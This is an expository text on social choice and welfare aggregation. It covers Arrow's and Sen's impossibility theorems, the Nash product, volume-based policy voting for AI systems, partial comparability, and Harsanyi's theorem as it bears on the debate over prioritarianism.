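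Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. Roberts sets out the four conditions that no procedure can meet together when there are three or more options. The procedure must produce a social ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain). If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must place it higher (Pareto). The social ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two (independence). Finally, no single person's preferences may always prevail (non-dictatorship).

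Sen asked whether the impossibility arises because the procedure discards the sizes of people's gains and losses. He proved that it remains even if the procedure can use cardinal utilities, such as vNM utilities, as long as it cannot compare them between people.

The reason is the independence condition. A gap in one person's utility is large or small only relative to that person's other gaps. Ben's fall from 9 to 4 is large if the worst option would leave him at 3, and tiny if it would leave him at −5,000. But under independence, the procedure cannot use that third option when it ranks X and Y. Each person then supplies only two numbers, and rescaling can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Dividing Ann's numbers by 4 turns 0 and 4 into 0 and 1. Dividing Ben's by 5 and subtracting 0.8 turns 9 and 4 into 1 and 0. X is now (0, 1) and Y is (1, 0), and the only information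 left is who prefers which option. Arrow started with the same information, so his theorem applies.

With two people, the proof that one must be a dictator takes only a few steps. Suppose Ann prefers Y to X and Ben prefers X to Y. Society must rank one of these options at least as high as the other. Say it ranks Ben's choice, X, at least as high as Y. By independence, it does so whenever Ann and Ben disagree in this way, whatever they think of other options. Now add an option Z that both rank below Y. Society must rank Y above Z, because both people do, so it must also rank X above Z. Ben ranks X above Z too, but Ann could rank them either way. By independence, society therefore ranks X above Z whenever Ben does, even if Ann disagrees. Repeating this step extends the result to every pair of options, so Ben is a dictator.

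Someone can accept this proof and still refuse to compare people's utilities, because giving up independence also avoids its conclusion. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) attributes the decision to impose independence on every ethical method of combining preferences to a positivist standard of meaning, and calls the decision unfortunate. Two of the rules that opponents of comparison can use, the Nash product and policy aggregation, do not satisfy independence.

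### Unanimity

A more cautious response is to judge only changes that don't put people's interests in conflict. Under the rule in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, a change raises social utility only if it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no available change would improve it in this way. Moving from Y to X makes Ann worse off, and moving from X to Y makes Ben worse off, so both outcomes are Pareto optimal and the rule does not rank one above the other.

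Arrow thought the Pareto principle too weak to guide policy. Economists might show that abolishing a commodity tax and redistributing income would benefit everyone, but many different redistributions would do so, and society needs a principle for choosing one before it can act. He also saw no reason to consider only changes that harm nobody, unless the status quo has special moral standing. Nicholas Kaldor had proposed a more permissive test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. Tibor Scitovsky showed that this test can count both a change and its reversal as improvements.

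AI systems that each serve one person face the same limit. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study people who each delegate their decisions to their own agent. They prove that if every agent has exactly its user's preferences, and the agents are fully competent and cooperate perfectly, the result is Pareto optimal for the users. But it may not give the users the highest total utility unless the ratio between the magnitude of an agent's utilities and the magnitude of its user's is the same for every agent. Suppose Ann's agent multiplies her numbers by three, which leaves its choices between gambles the same as hers, while Ben's agent uses his numbers unchanged. The agents' total is then 9 in X and 16 in Y, so they choose Y, although Ann and Ben's own total is higher in X.

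### The Nash product and its zero

The Nash product chooses between Pareto-optimal outcomes without a common unit. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players want to go to a concert together. Bach gives the first player 4 and the second 1, Stravinsky gives each of them 2, and both get 0 if they go to different concerts. Bach has the highest sum, and Stravinsky has the highest minimum. Tossing a fair coin that both can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. The product of those averages is 4.5, against 4 for either concert, so the Nash product selects the coin. Multiplying the second player's numbers by 10 would give Stravinsky the highest sum and Bach the highest minimum, but the coin would still have the highest product.

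The zero in this example is what the players get if they fail to coordinate. Bargaining theorists call this outcome the disagreement point and measure each person's utility as a gain over it. Changing the disagreement point can change the result. If the second player could get 0.5 by staying at home, her gains would be 0.5 from Bach and 1.5 from Stravinsky. The product of the players' gains would then be highest for a lottery that picks Bach a quarter of the time. Her average utility would rise from 1.5 to 1.75 because she would have less to lose if they failed to agree.

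Maximising the product of people's gains can fail to prioritise the worse off. It is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of those gains, which resembles the isoelastic rule with γ = 1. But it gives extra weight to whoever has gained least over the disagreement point, and that person may have been comfortable to begin with. If disagreement would leave Ann destitute and Ben rich, the rule still counts both as starting from zero, so Ann's poverty gives her no stronger claim.

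Using the disagreement point also causes the violation of independence. Lowering that point from 0 to −20 for both Ann and Ben adds 20 to all their gains, which, as we saw, changes the option with the higher product from Y to X, although neither option has changed. Engineers who gave an AI system this objective would have to decide whether "disagreement" means the world as it is now, the world with the system switched off, or something else.

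### Scoring policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues compare each way the system could act with all the others, so they need no disagreement point. They model the system's environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each state. Everyone shares the environment, but each person has their own reward function and prefers policies with a higher expected return, such as the long-run average reward.

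An ordinary voting rule could in principle combine each person's ranking of all the policies, but a process with 243 states and 6 actions has 6²⁴³ policies, a 190-digit number, even if we exclude random choices. Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure volume instead of counting policies. In the long-run case, they describe each policy by the share of time the system would spend in each state taking each action. These shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. The share of time spent in a state must also equal the share of steps that lead into it. All these conditions are linear, so the possible lists of shares form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, called the state-action occupancy polytope.

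Ann's expected return from a policy is the sum of each share multiplied by her reward for that state and action. Because this formula is linear, policies that are equally good for her lie on a flat slice through the polytope, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. Her score for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume on the worse side. This is also the chance that she would prefer the policy to one drawn uniformly at random from the polytope. Doubling her rewards doubles the return on each slice but doesn't move the slices, so her scores stay the same.

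Suppose there is only one state, in which the system repeatedly chooses between X and Y. The polytope is then a line from "always X" to "always Y". A policy that chooses Y 30 per cent of the time scores 0.3 for Ann and 0.7 for Ben, and these scores would be the same even if Ben's 9 were 900.

Several voting rules can use these scores. The Borda rule adds them up. Approval rules count how many people give a policy a score above some threshold, such as 0.9. A rule based on veto power lets every group block a share of the policies equal to its share of the population. A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone gives it a score of at least q, and the max-quantile rule selects a policy with the highest q that any policy can reach. For Ann and Ben, it selects the policy that chooses X half the time and Y half the time, which each of them scores at 0.5.

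Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of all policies, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d + 1))ᵈ of the volume on each side. This minimum share is a half for a line and four ninths for a triangle, and it falls towards 1/e as d grows. Ann's slice through the centroid is one such cut, so she, like everyone else, prefers the centroid policy to at least that share of all policies.

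The guarantee cannot be improved. Suppose there are three actions and three people, each of whom objects to a different action. Under any policy, at least one of them must put up with the action they object to a third of the time or more. The policies that are even worse for that person form a triangle with sides at most two thirds as long as the original's, and so at most four ninths of its area. (The example in the paper has each person wanting a different action, but then a policy can score five ninths with everyone, so we have to reverse the preferences to reach the bound.)

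The centroid policy ignores what people want, and there may be another policy that everyone prefers to 99 per cent of the alternatives. An algorithm can search for it by trying a share q, working out the return each person needs to prefer a policy to that share of the alternatives, and checking whether any policy gives everyone at least that return. It raises q if one does and lowers q if none does. If several policies are tied at the end, Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest sum of expected returns. But that sum depends on people's units, unless engineers first rescale everyone's returns by some convention, such as 0 for a person's worst policy and 1 for their best.

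### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared six rules on a simulated inspection task. Each of five warehouses is normal, at risk or having an incident, which makes 243 possible states. At each step, the system can inspect one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or inspect none. A warehouse it doesn't inspect may get worse, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Each person cares about particular warehouses and suffers a penalty between 100 and 250 when one of them has an incident and the system is not inspecting it. The experimenters multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of people. They estimated people's scores from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over 10 instances.

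In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people each cared about a random selection. The Gini index measures inequality between people's returns, with 0 for perfect equality. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the returns, and higher values are better.

| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
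|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.05 | 0.202 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.22 | 0.213 | 0.47 |
| Approval, threshold 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.52 | 0.135 | 0.67 |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.53 | 0.126 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.54 | 0.103 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.54 | 0.063 | 0.65 |

The utilitarian rule almost ignored one person. The egalitarian rule, which puts the worst-off person first, also produced unequal results, because it identified that person by their raw returns. All returns in this task are losses, so someone whose returns are on a larger scale looks worse off. The max-quantile rule had the lowest Gini index in both versions, though with ten people its Nash welfare was slightly below that of the Borda and approval rules.

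However, the experimenters calculated both measures from returns that they had rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each person. Rescaling removes the random scales, which favours rules that ignore scale. If the scales had reflected real differences in what people had at stake, for example because one person stored medicine and another stored garden furniture, the utilitarian rule would have been right to protect the medicine. That choice would still have scored as unfair on the Gini index. None of the six rules adds up the rescaled returns, and including one that did would have made the comparison more even. The experiment therefore shows how much arbitrary scales can distort the sum and the minimum, but it gives no evidence that differences of scale are always arbitrary.

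### Comparing shares of policy volume

The max-quantile rule compares Ann's and Ben's scores, though it never compares their rewards. If Ann gives a policy 0.4 and Ben gives it 0.5, the rule will lower his score to raise hers. But Ben may have far more at stake than Ann. Equal shares of policy volume would then represent very unequal amounts of well-being, and the rule would still trade one person's interests against the other's at a definite rate.

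A defender can reply that the scores measure influence, not well-being, just as giving everyone one vote doesn't imply that everyone has the same amount at stake in an election. This is consistent, but it means giving up the aim of favouring the worse off. The rule favours whoever does worst by their own ranking of the available policies, even if that person is a billionaire.

The scores also depend on how engineers describe the options. Suppose they add an action X′ that does exactly what X does. The polytope for Ann and Ben changes from a line to a triangle, and more of its volume now lies near the policies that Ben likes. If the system chooses Y a fraction y of the time, Ben's score is (1 − y)² and Ann's is 1 − (1 − y)². The max-quantile rule makes the two scores equal at a y of about 0.29, so the duplicate has cut Ann's favourite option from 50 per cent of the time to about 29 per cent.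 Engineers could delete exact duplicates, but near-duplicates have almost the same effect. Engineers who decide which actions to list separately would therefore also be deciding how much weight Ann's preferences get against Ben's.

### Partial comparability

If opponents of comparison weigh people's interests against each other anyway, it may be better to compare them openly, if only roughly. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only two extremes, full comparability and none. He asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose a million Romans each lost 1 unit of utility and Nero gained 10. For his gain to equal their losses, one of his units would have to be worth 100,000 of theirs, and we can reject that without knowing the true exchange rate between their units.

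As Pivato explains, Sen's model adds up weighted utilities but leaves the weights uncertain within limits. One outcome is better than another if its weighted sum is higher for every permitted set of weights. If different weights give different answers, the model does not rank the two outcomes.

Suppose one unit of Ann's utility is worth between half and twice as much as one unit of Ben's. Moving from X to Y gives Ann 4 and costs Ben 5, so it is an improvement only if her unit is worth more than 1.25 of his. It could be worth more or less than that, so X and Y can't be ranked. Another option gives them (12, 8), compared with (0, 9) under X, so Ann gains 12 and Ben loses 1. Even if her unit is worth only half of his, her gain is worth 6 of his units, so this option is better than X. A rule requiring unanimity could not rank it above X, because Ben loses.

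If we permitted every positive weight, only unanimous judgments would remain, whereas a single permitted ratio would let the model rank every pair. Evidence can move us between these extremes. For example, if we learned that Ann's unit was worth at least 1.3 of Ben's, Y would beat X. A follower of Robbins can object that the limits are value judgments. But they are much weaker judgments than an exact exchange rate, and someone who refuses to set any limits cannot answer the question about Nero.

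Sen's weights compare units of utility, which is enough for a utilitarian sum, but a prioritarian also needs to compare levels. Pivato's model allows rough comparisons of levels. It describes a person by their physical state (such as health and wealth) and psychological state (such as beliefs, desires and emotions), and ranks these combinations as far as possible. For example, Zara, who is healthy and safe along with her family and friends, is better off than Juan, whose family and friends are suffering with him in a concentration camp. If their circumstances were similar, the ranking might not determine who is better off.

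Pivato argues that people already make such comparisons within their own lives. Someone may say that she enjoys playing the piano more than she did as a teenager, or choose a course of therapy because of the person she expects to become. In each case she compares states of mind with different desires and personalities. One might object that memory connects her to her teenage self, but nothing similar connects Ann to Ben. Pivato proposes that people can judge minds close to their own, and that we can join many of these local comparisons into a wider ranking if they are consistent with one another. He thinks that even imprecise comparisons can settle many large questions, such as whether to move wealth from the very rich to the destitute or to quarantine a few people to protect millions.

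An incomplete ranking can also allow for disagreement about how much priority the worse off should get. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, keep Pigou–Dalton, Separability and Continuity but let the ranking leave some pairs undecided. Their motivating examples are disputes about inequality in climate policy and in a pandemic. Even if Ann's and Ben's numbers were on a common scale, people who disagreed about whether to add the numbers or their square roots would disagree about whether X or Y is better, though they would all prefer (12, 8) to both.

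An AI system may still have to act when the ranking is incomplete. Arrow pointed out in 1973 that an agent needs a complete ranking to get an unambiguous answer in every decision. Sen and others have replied that insisting on a complete ranking may be neither possible nor appropriate where people's values conflict. The system could discard any option that another available option beats under every permitted weight. If X and Y were the only options left, it could toss a coin or refer the choice to a person, without treating either as better.

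## The view that utilities should be added and priority adds nothing

Even if engineers could settle how one unit of Ann's utility compares with one unit of Ben's, they would still have to choose between adding up utilities and giving extra weight to whoever is worse off. Utilitarians favour adding, and they think extra weight for the worse off is either a mistake or utilitarianism in other words. Their main argument is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

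### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem applies to prospects, such as a coin toss between X and Y, as well as to outcomes that are certain. Harsanyi stated it in terms of preferences. The philosopher Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, restates it in terms of what is better for people, with three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the vNM conditions.
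- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the same conditions.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall.

Economists call the last premise ex ante Pareto, because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. The other two premises give each person a vNM utility function, and give overall goodness a vNM function v of its own. Harsanyi proved that v must be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

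v(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + a_N u_N(x),

with a positive weight for each person.

The case of Ann and Ben illustrates the proof. Suppose three further outcomes give them utilities of (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and let the overall values of these outcomes be 0, 10a and 10b. Option Y gives each person a utility of 4. A lottery with a 40 per cent chance of (10, 0), a 40 per cent chance of (0, 10) and a 20 per cent chance of (0, 0) also gives each of them an expected utility of 4. For each person, the lottery is therefore exactly as good as Y, so by ex ante Pareto it is exactly as good overall. Because v is a vNM function, the value of the lottery is 0.4 × 10a + 0.4 × 10b + 0.2 × 0, or 4a + 4b, so Y has this value too.

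Option X gives Ann 0 and Ben 9. These are also their expected utilities from a 90 per cent chance of (0, 10) and a 10 per cent chance of (0, 0), so the value of X is 9b. By the same reasoning, each outcome is worth a times Ann's utility plus b times Ben's. Both weights are positive because (10, 0) is better than (0, 0) for Ann and no worse for Ben, while (0, 10) is better than (0, 0) for Ben and no worse for Ann.

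The premises can be weaker than Harsanyi's. The philosopher Cibinel notes that the overall ranking need not satisfy all the vNM conditions. Two principles, together with some weak assumptions, are enough to require a sum of utilities: ex ante Pareto, and the principle that a prospect is better if it turns out better in every possible case.

### Weights without a common unit

The theorem does not determine whether X or Y is better, because any positive a and b satisfy all three premises. Y is better if 4a + 4b is more than 9b, which means a must be more than 1.25 times b. The same ratio appears in Sen's model of partial comparability.

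The weights in a sum of utilities mean nothing until someone has compared the units in which each person's utility is measured, so equal weights alone don't ensure that people are treated equally. If Ann's numbers are doubled and her weight is halved, every overall judgment stays the same. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, accordingly describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, regard measuring and comparing utilities as a key difficulty in putting utilitarianism into practice.

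This also explains why the theorem is consistent with Sen's proof that only dictatorial rules satisfy his conditions when people's utilities are on separate scales. Sen considered procedures that must work for every possible combination of utilities, whereas Harsanyi took one set of preferences as given, so the weights can be adjusted to offset any change of unit. If Ann's preferences changed, the theorem would not determine her new weight.

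### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had another argument, which does give everyone the same weight. Suppose you had to choose between X and Y knowing only that you had an even chance of being Ann or Ben. X would give you an expected utility of 4.5 and Y would give you 4, so you would choose X if you maximised expected utility. With N people, you would have a 1/N chance of being each of them and would rank outcomes by average utility. For a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as the sum. Philosophers call this imagined ignorance a veil of ignorance.

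The argument depends on comparing people's utilities, since you must put Ann's 4 and Ben's 9 on a single scale before you can average them. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagination. In a passage Broome quotes, Harsanyi compares the utility he would get from a new car with the utility a friend would get from a new sailboat. To do this, he would have to ask what utility he would get from the sailboat if he had taken up sailing and had his friend's skill. A follower of Robbins would reply that two people could imagine this equally carefully and reach different answers.

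Even with comparable numbers, the chooser need not maximise the average. Buchak, whose relative prioritarianism weights people by rank, thinks that someone behind the veil should pay more attention to the worse possibilities. A chooser who gave two thirds of the weight to the worse position would choose Y. Another chooser might maximise expected utility but dislike risks to well-being, with a utility equal, for example, to the square root of her well-being. If Ann's and Ben's numbers were levels of well-being, she too would choose Y, and she would rank outcomes in general as a prioritarian does.

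One can also doubt that the choice behind the veil resembles a choice between people. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (2009) distinguishes the imaginary lottery over who you will be from the real risks that each person faces. It shows that an observer who keeps the two separate can accept axioms like Harsanyi's without adding up utilities as he did, and can also consider fairness and people's different attitudes to risk.

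### Ex ante Pareto against priority

The aggregation theorem does not need a veil, and it is a stronger challenge to prioritarians. If we assume Bernoulli's hypothesis for now, a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people, Carlie and Dave. In one prospect, one of them gets 80 and the other gets 20, depending on a fair coin flip. In the other prospect, both get 50 for certain.

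Each person expects 50 under both prospects, so the prospects are equally good by ex ante Pareto. But (50, 50) is better than (80, 20) by Pigou–Dalton, because a pure transfer of 30 to the worse-off person produces it. The certain 50 is therefore better however the coin lands. By state dominance, the principle that a prospect is better if its outcome is better in every possible case, the certain prospect is better overall, which contradicts ex ante Pareto. Anyone who accepts Pigou–Dalton has to give up either ex ante Pareto or state dominance.

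The conflict can also make a prioritarian choose what is worse for everyone in expectation. With g(w) = √w, the distribution (80, 20) scores 13.42, the same as (45, 45). Giving both people 46 for certain scores 13.56, so a prioritarian prefers it to the coin toss whether the toss gives (80, 20) or (20, 80), although Carlie and Dave each expect 4 units less from it. Utilitarians don't face this problem because, as *Assessing risky social situations* points out, the sum of people's expected utilities equals the expected value of the sum. It therefore makes no difference whether we average over the risks before or after adding up the people.

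Prioritarians can reply that any ranking that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle faces the same conflict. Utilitarians avoid it only by treating (80, 20) and (50, 50) as equally good. The reply is fair, but prioritarians must still choose which principle to give up.

### Three prioritarian rules for risk

Prioritarians have proposed three main ways to rank prospects. Ex post prioritarianism takes the expected value of the prioritarian scores of the possible outcomes. Ex ante prioritarianism applies g to each person's expected well-being and adds up the results. The third rule takes the expected value of each outcome's equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of well-being that would be exactly as good as the outcome if everyone had it. If two people have well-being of 80 and 20 and g is the square root, that level is 45.

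The table compares these rules with the utilitarian sum. The first two columns give scores for the coin toss and the certain 46, using the square root for the prioritarian rules. Prospect separability means that the ranking of prospects does not depend on people who are certain to be unaffected by the choice.

| Rule | Coin toss | 46 each | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Prospect separability |
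|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100 | 92 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ex post | 13.42 | 13.56 | yes | no | yes |
| Ex ante | 14.14 | 13.56 | no | yes | yes |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 45 | 46 | yes | no | no |

Ex ante prioritarianism favours the coin toss because it gives both people good prospects. But once the coin has landed, one person is certain to get 80 and the other 20, and the rule ranks that outcome below 46 each. Someone who followed the rule would choose the toss knowing that they would want to reverse the choice, whatever the result.

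Ex post prioritarianism has a different difficulty. Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, argues that prioritarianism sometimes recommends acts that increase inequality, lower total well-being and make everyone's prospects worse. This can happen at least when the total is an expected one. Suppose a coin toss leaves Carlie and Dave both at 0 or both at 100, while the alternative gives Carlie 36 and Dave 49 for certain. The toss always produces equality, and both people expect more from it. But its expected prioritarian score is 10, against 13 for the alternative, so prioritarianism recommends the alternative. The usual defence of overriding people's prospects is that doing so prevents inequality, which fails here because the alternative creates it.

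In this case, the rule based on equally distributed equivalents chooses the toss, which scores 50 against 42.25 for the alternative. More generally, the rule respects ex ante Pareto when everyone is equally well off in every possible outcome. But it also makes the choice depend on how well off unaffected people are.

Some prioritarians refuse to rank acts by their prospects. Nils Holtug judges acts by the outcomes they will actually produce, both morally and for each person's own good. On his view, the certain 46 is better than the toss because it will actually lead to the better outcome. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes still needs a way to decide, but Holtug treats that as a separate question.

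Other philosophers disagree about which of Harsanyi's premises to reject. Broome reports that Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the overall ranking satisfies the vNM conditions. In a familiar example, a drug can save either Ann or Ben, but not both. Tossing a coin may seem better than giving the drug to Ann outright, even if saving Ann and saving Ben are equally good. But a vNM function must assign the toss the same value as saving Ann, because the average of two equal numbers is the same number. David McCarthy also rejects this premise in defending ex ante prioritarianism, while Wlodek Rabinowicz rejects ex ante Pareto.

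### A choice that affects one person

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that prioritarians are wrong even about cases where only one person's interests are at stake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of their case, Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and must be treated before anyone knows which. Treatment for the severe impairment would leave her with a utility of 4 if she develops the severe impairment and 7 if she develops the slight one. Treatment for the slight impairment would leave her with 2 if she develops the severe impairment and 10 if she develops the slight one.

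Anandi's expected well-being is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second. An ex post prioritarian who ranks the treatments by the expected square root of her well-being must choose the first, because it scores 2.323 and the second scores 2.288. But if we are thinking only of Anandi, it is hard to see why we should choose the treatment that is worse for her.

Now suppose Bernard is certain to have the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and we can treat only one of them. Treatment would raise Bernard from 2 to 4, or Chimwala from 7 to 10. It seems fair to treat Bernard, although Chimwala would gain more. The ex post prioritarian agrees, but for the same reason as before, since the scores are twice those in Anandi's case. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this cannot account for the difference between a risk within one life and a conflict between two people. An egalitarian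 can maximise Anandi's expected well-being and still give Bernard priority, because only Bernard's case involves inequality.

Parfit answered with a hybrid view that gives priority both to people with bad outcomes and to people with bad prospects. This weakens the case for priority when only one person is involved. Otsuka replies in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility* that the hybrid still gives the wrong answer. He adapts Nagel's family to have only one child, who has an even chance of developing a severe disability. Moving to the suburb would help the child slightly more if he stays healthy than moving to the city would if he becomes disabled. Parfit's view still requires moving to the city, but Otsuka thinks one may choose the suburb because an ideally rational child, thinking of his own interests, would prefer it.

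A parent might have this permission only because of a special duty to look after their child's interests. Otsuka therefore gives the decision to an aunt who is not the child's guardian and has no time to ask what he wants. Otsuka thinks she may still choose the suburb, because no second child has a competing claim.

Prioritarians can restrict their rule to conflicts between people, or accept its verdict. Those who accept it might say that a benefit to a child matters more in a future where the child is badly off, even if no other child exists. Replacing the ex post rule with the one based on equally distributed equivalents also gives Anandi the treatment that is better for her. But if we add a bystander whom neither treatment affects, her treatment can depend on how well the bystander's life is going. The second treatment is better if the bystander is at 10 (7.62 to 7.55), but the first is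 better if the bystander is at 100 (37.99 to 37.94).

Broome thinks Harsanyi has received too little attention in this dispute. If the three premises are true, risks within a life and conflicts between lives must count in the same way. Anyone who denies this has to say which premise is false, and Broome complains that Otsuka and Voorhoeve do not say.

### Whether vNM utility measures well-being

The argument against prioritarianism has so far assumed that vNM utility measures well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi never established this. Harsanyi's theorem shows that overall goodness is a weighted sum of vNM utilities, but utilitarians want it to be a sum of well-being. Sen called it "primarily a representation theorem" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018), a result about how to write down a ranking rather than a case for utilitarianism. Mongin and Pivato (2018)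 warn against confusing this technical objection with the older ethical objections to utilitarianism.

Arrow had raised the problem in 1951. If someone maximises the expected value of u, we can also describe her as maximising the expected value of the square root of u². Her choices are the same under both descriptions, so we can't tell from them whether u or u² measures how well off she is. Arrow thought treating u as the ethical measure would let people's "tastes … for gambling" determine how society distributes income.

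Bernoulli's hypothesis would close the gap, but Broome finds it implausible at first sight. Suppose the goodness of your day equals the number of hours you spend thinking about philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that one hour for certain is no better for you than an even chance of two hours or none. Broome suggests that Harsanyi accepted the hypothesis because economists used "utility" both for well-being and for a number that represents preferences.

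As the traveller's choice between Bangkok and a gamble showed, we cannot tell from a person's choices how much they reflect the size of a benefit and how much they reflect a dislike of risk. Dietrich (2026) shows in *Welfare vs. Utility* that a person's vNM utility could rise more and more slowly with wealth even if each extra dollar added more welfare than the one before, provided she disliked risks to her welfare strongly enough.

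If we drop Bernoulli's hypothesis, the clash between ex ante Pareto and priority can disappear. Suppose that a person's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. The coin toss between 80 and 20 then gives Carlie and Dave an expected utility of 6.71 each, while a certain 46 gives them 6.78 each. The certain 46 is better for both of them, so the ex post prioritarian who chooses it satisfies ex ante Pareto, and the person who adds up well-being and chooses the toss violates it.

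Harsanyi's theorem then becomes an argument for priority, and Broome considers it by far the strongest. Overall goodness is the sum of people's vNM utilities, and each utility is a concave function of well-being. The same curve determines how bad risk is for a person and how bad inequality is for society. This is surprising, because fairness seems to matter for inequality but not for a risk that affects only one person.

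But the match must be exact. If people's vNM utilities are the square roots of their well-being and society uses the logarithm of well-being, ex post prioritarianism again violates ex ante Pareto, and so does utilitarianism. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that everyone has the same curve. Suppose Ann's vNM utility is the square root of her well-being, while Ben's equals his well-being because he is neutral about risk. Even with equal weights, overall goodness is then √w for Ann plus w for Ben. If both are at 25, a small gain to Ben counts ten times as much as the same gain to Ann, only because their attitudes to risk differ. This way of weighing gains is neither utilitarian nor prioritarian, and it treats equally well-off people differently.

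### Renaming g(w)

Broome also gave an argument that prioritarianism isn't a separate view from utilitarianism. Any prioritarian sum of g(w) becomes a plain sum if we define a new measure of well-being, w*, as equal to g(w). In the example of Ann and Ben, a prioritarian who uses the square root for g scores X at 0 + 3 and Y at 2 + 2. A utilitarian would calculate the same scores if they thought that Ann's well-being was 0 and Ben's was 3 in X, and that both people's was 2 in Y.

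The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that w and w* differ in substance. Measured by w, Ben loses 5 in moving from X to Y and Ann gains 4, so Ben has more at stake. Measured by w*, Ben loses 1 and Ann gains 2, so Ann has more at stake. If these are claims about the size of benefits, they cannot both be true. We should therefore settle on a measure of well-being before we choose a moral ranking, instead of adjusting the measure until the ranking becomes a plain sum.

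This reply works only if something other than the moral ranking determines how large a benefit is. Broome argues that one amount of well-being is greater than another if it counts for more when we weigh them against each other. Suppose a sure outcome is better for Ann than an even chance of something better or something worse. This may be because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. The comparison alone is weak evidence for that, because risk might be bad for her in itself. But Harsanyi's theorem shows that the same vNM numbers also determine how people's interests count against one another. Broome thinks a quantity with both roles is a plausible measure of well-being.

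A prioritarian can accept the theorem and reject that measure, but must then supply another. Some try to build one from judgments of how large benefits are, where those judgments do not depend on choices between gambles. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, agrees that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but finds their proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

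Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, takes Harsanyi's side for a different reason. Sen and Weymark assume that "well-being" refers to a definite quantity, so that we can ask whether vNM utility matches it. Greaves argues that the word is not precise enough to pick out one quantity. If so, Harsanyi defended utilitarianism as fully as anyone could coherently ask. The argument is persuasive against a prioritarian who has only an intuition that well-being has sizes, but it would no longer be persuasive if we could specify those sizes in some other way.

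### Priority on well-being and priority on vNM utility

Prioritarians who lack a separate measure of well-being sometimes apply g to vNM utility. Hilary Greaves argues in *Antiprioritarianism* (2015) that this produces a different theory. She distinguishes primitivist prioritarianism, which gives diminishing weight to a basic quantity of well-being, from technical prioritarianism, which gives diminishing weight to vNM utility. On her account, intuitions about priority for the worse off do not support the technical version.

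Those intuitions concern benefits of equal size. If vNM numbers represent only how prospects rank for a person, equal differences between them need not be equal benefits, and the intuitions give no reason to apply g to those numbers. *Primitivist prioritarianism* (Greaves 2016) quotes a similar point that Sen made in 1976. He denied proposing a non-linear welfare function on vNM utilities and said that such a proposal "would have been grotesque".

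Greaves illustrates the difference with a person called Olga. A fair coin toss would give her a vNM utility of 0 or 9, while the alternative gives her 4 for certain. The toss is better for her because its expected utility is higher, 4.5 to 4, and expected vNM utility represents how good an option is for her. A technical prioritarian who takes the square root of utility must say that the certain option is morally better, 2 to 1.5, although Olga is the only person affected.

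A primitivist could instead say that Olga's well-being is 0 or 81 under the toss and 16 for certain under the alternative, and that her vNM utility is the square root of her well-being. If moral value is also the square root of well-being, the toss has an expected moral value of 4.5 and the alternative has 4, the same as their expected utilities for Olga. The primitivist then gives extra weight to gains at low levels of well-being without overriding what is better for her.

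Greaves thinks that primitivism of this kind differs from utilitarianism only in terminology, but recommends it to people who cannot give up Pigou–Dalton. Primitivism still treats a risk to one person like a conflict between two people, so it does not answer Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection. It also works only if the same curve applies to both morality and each person's good.

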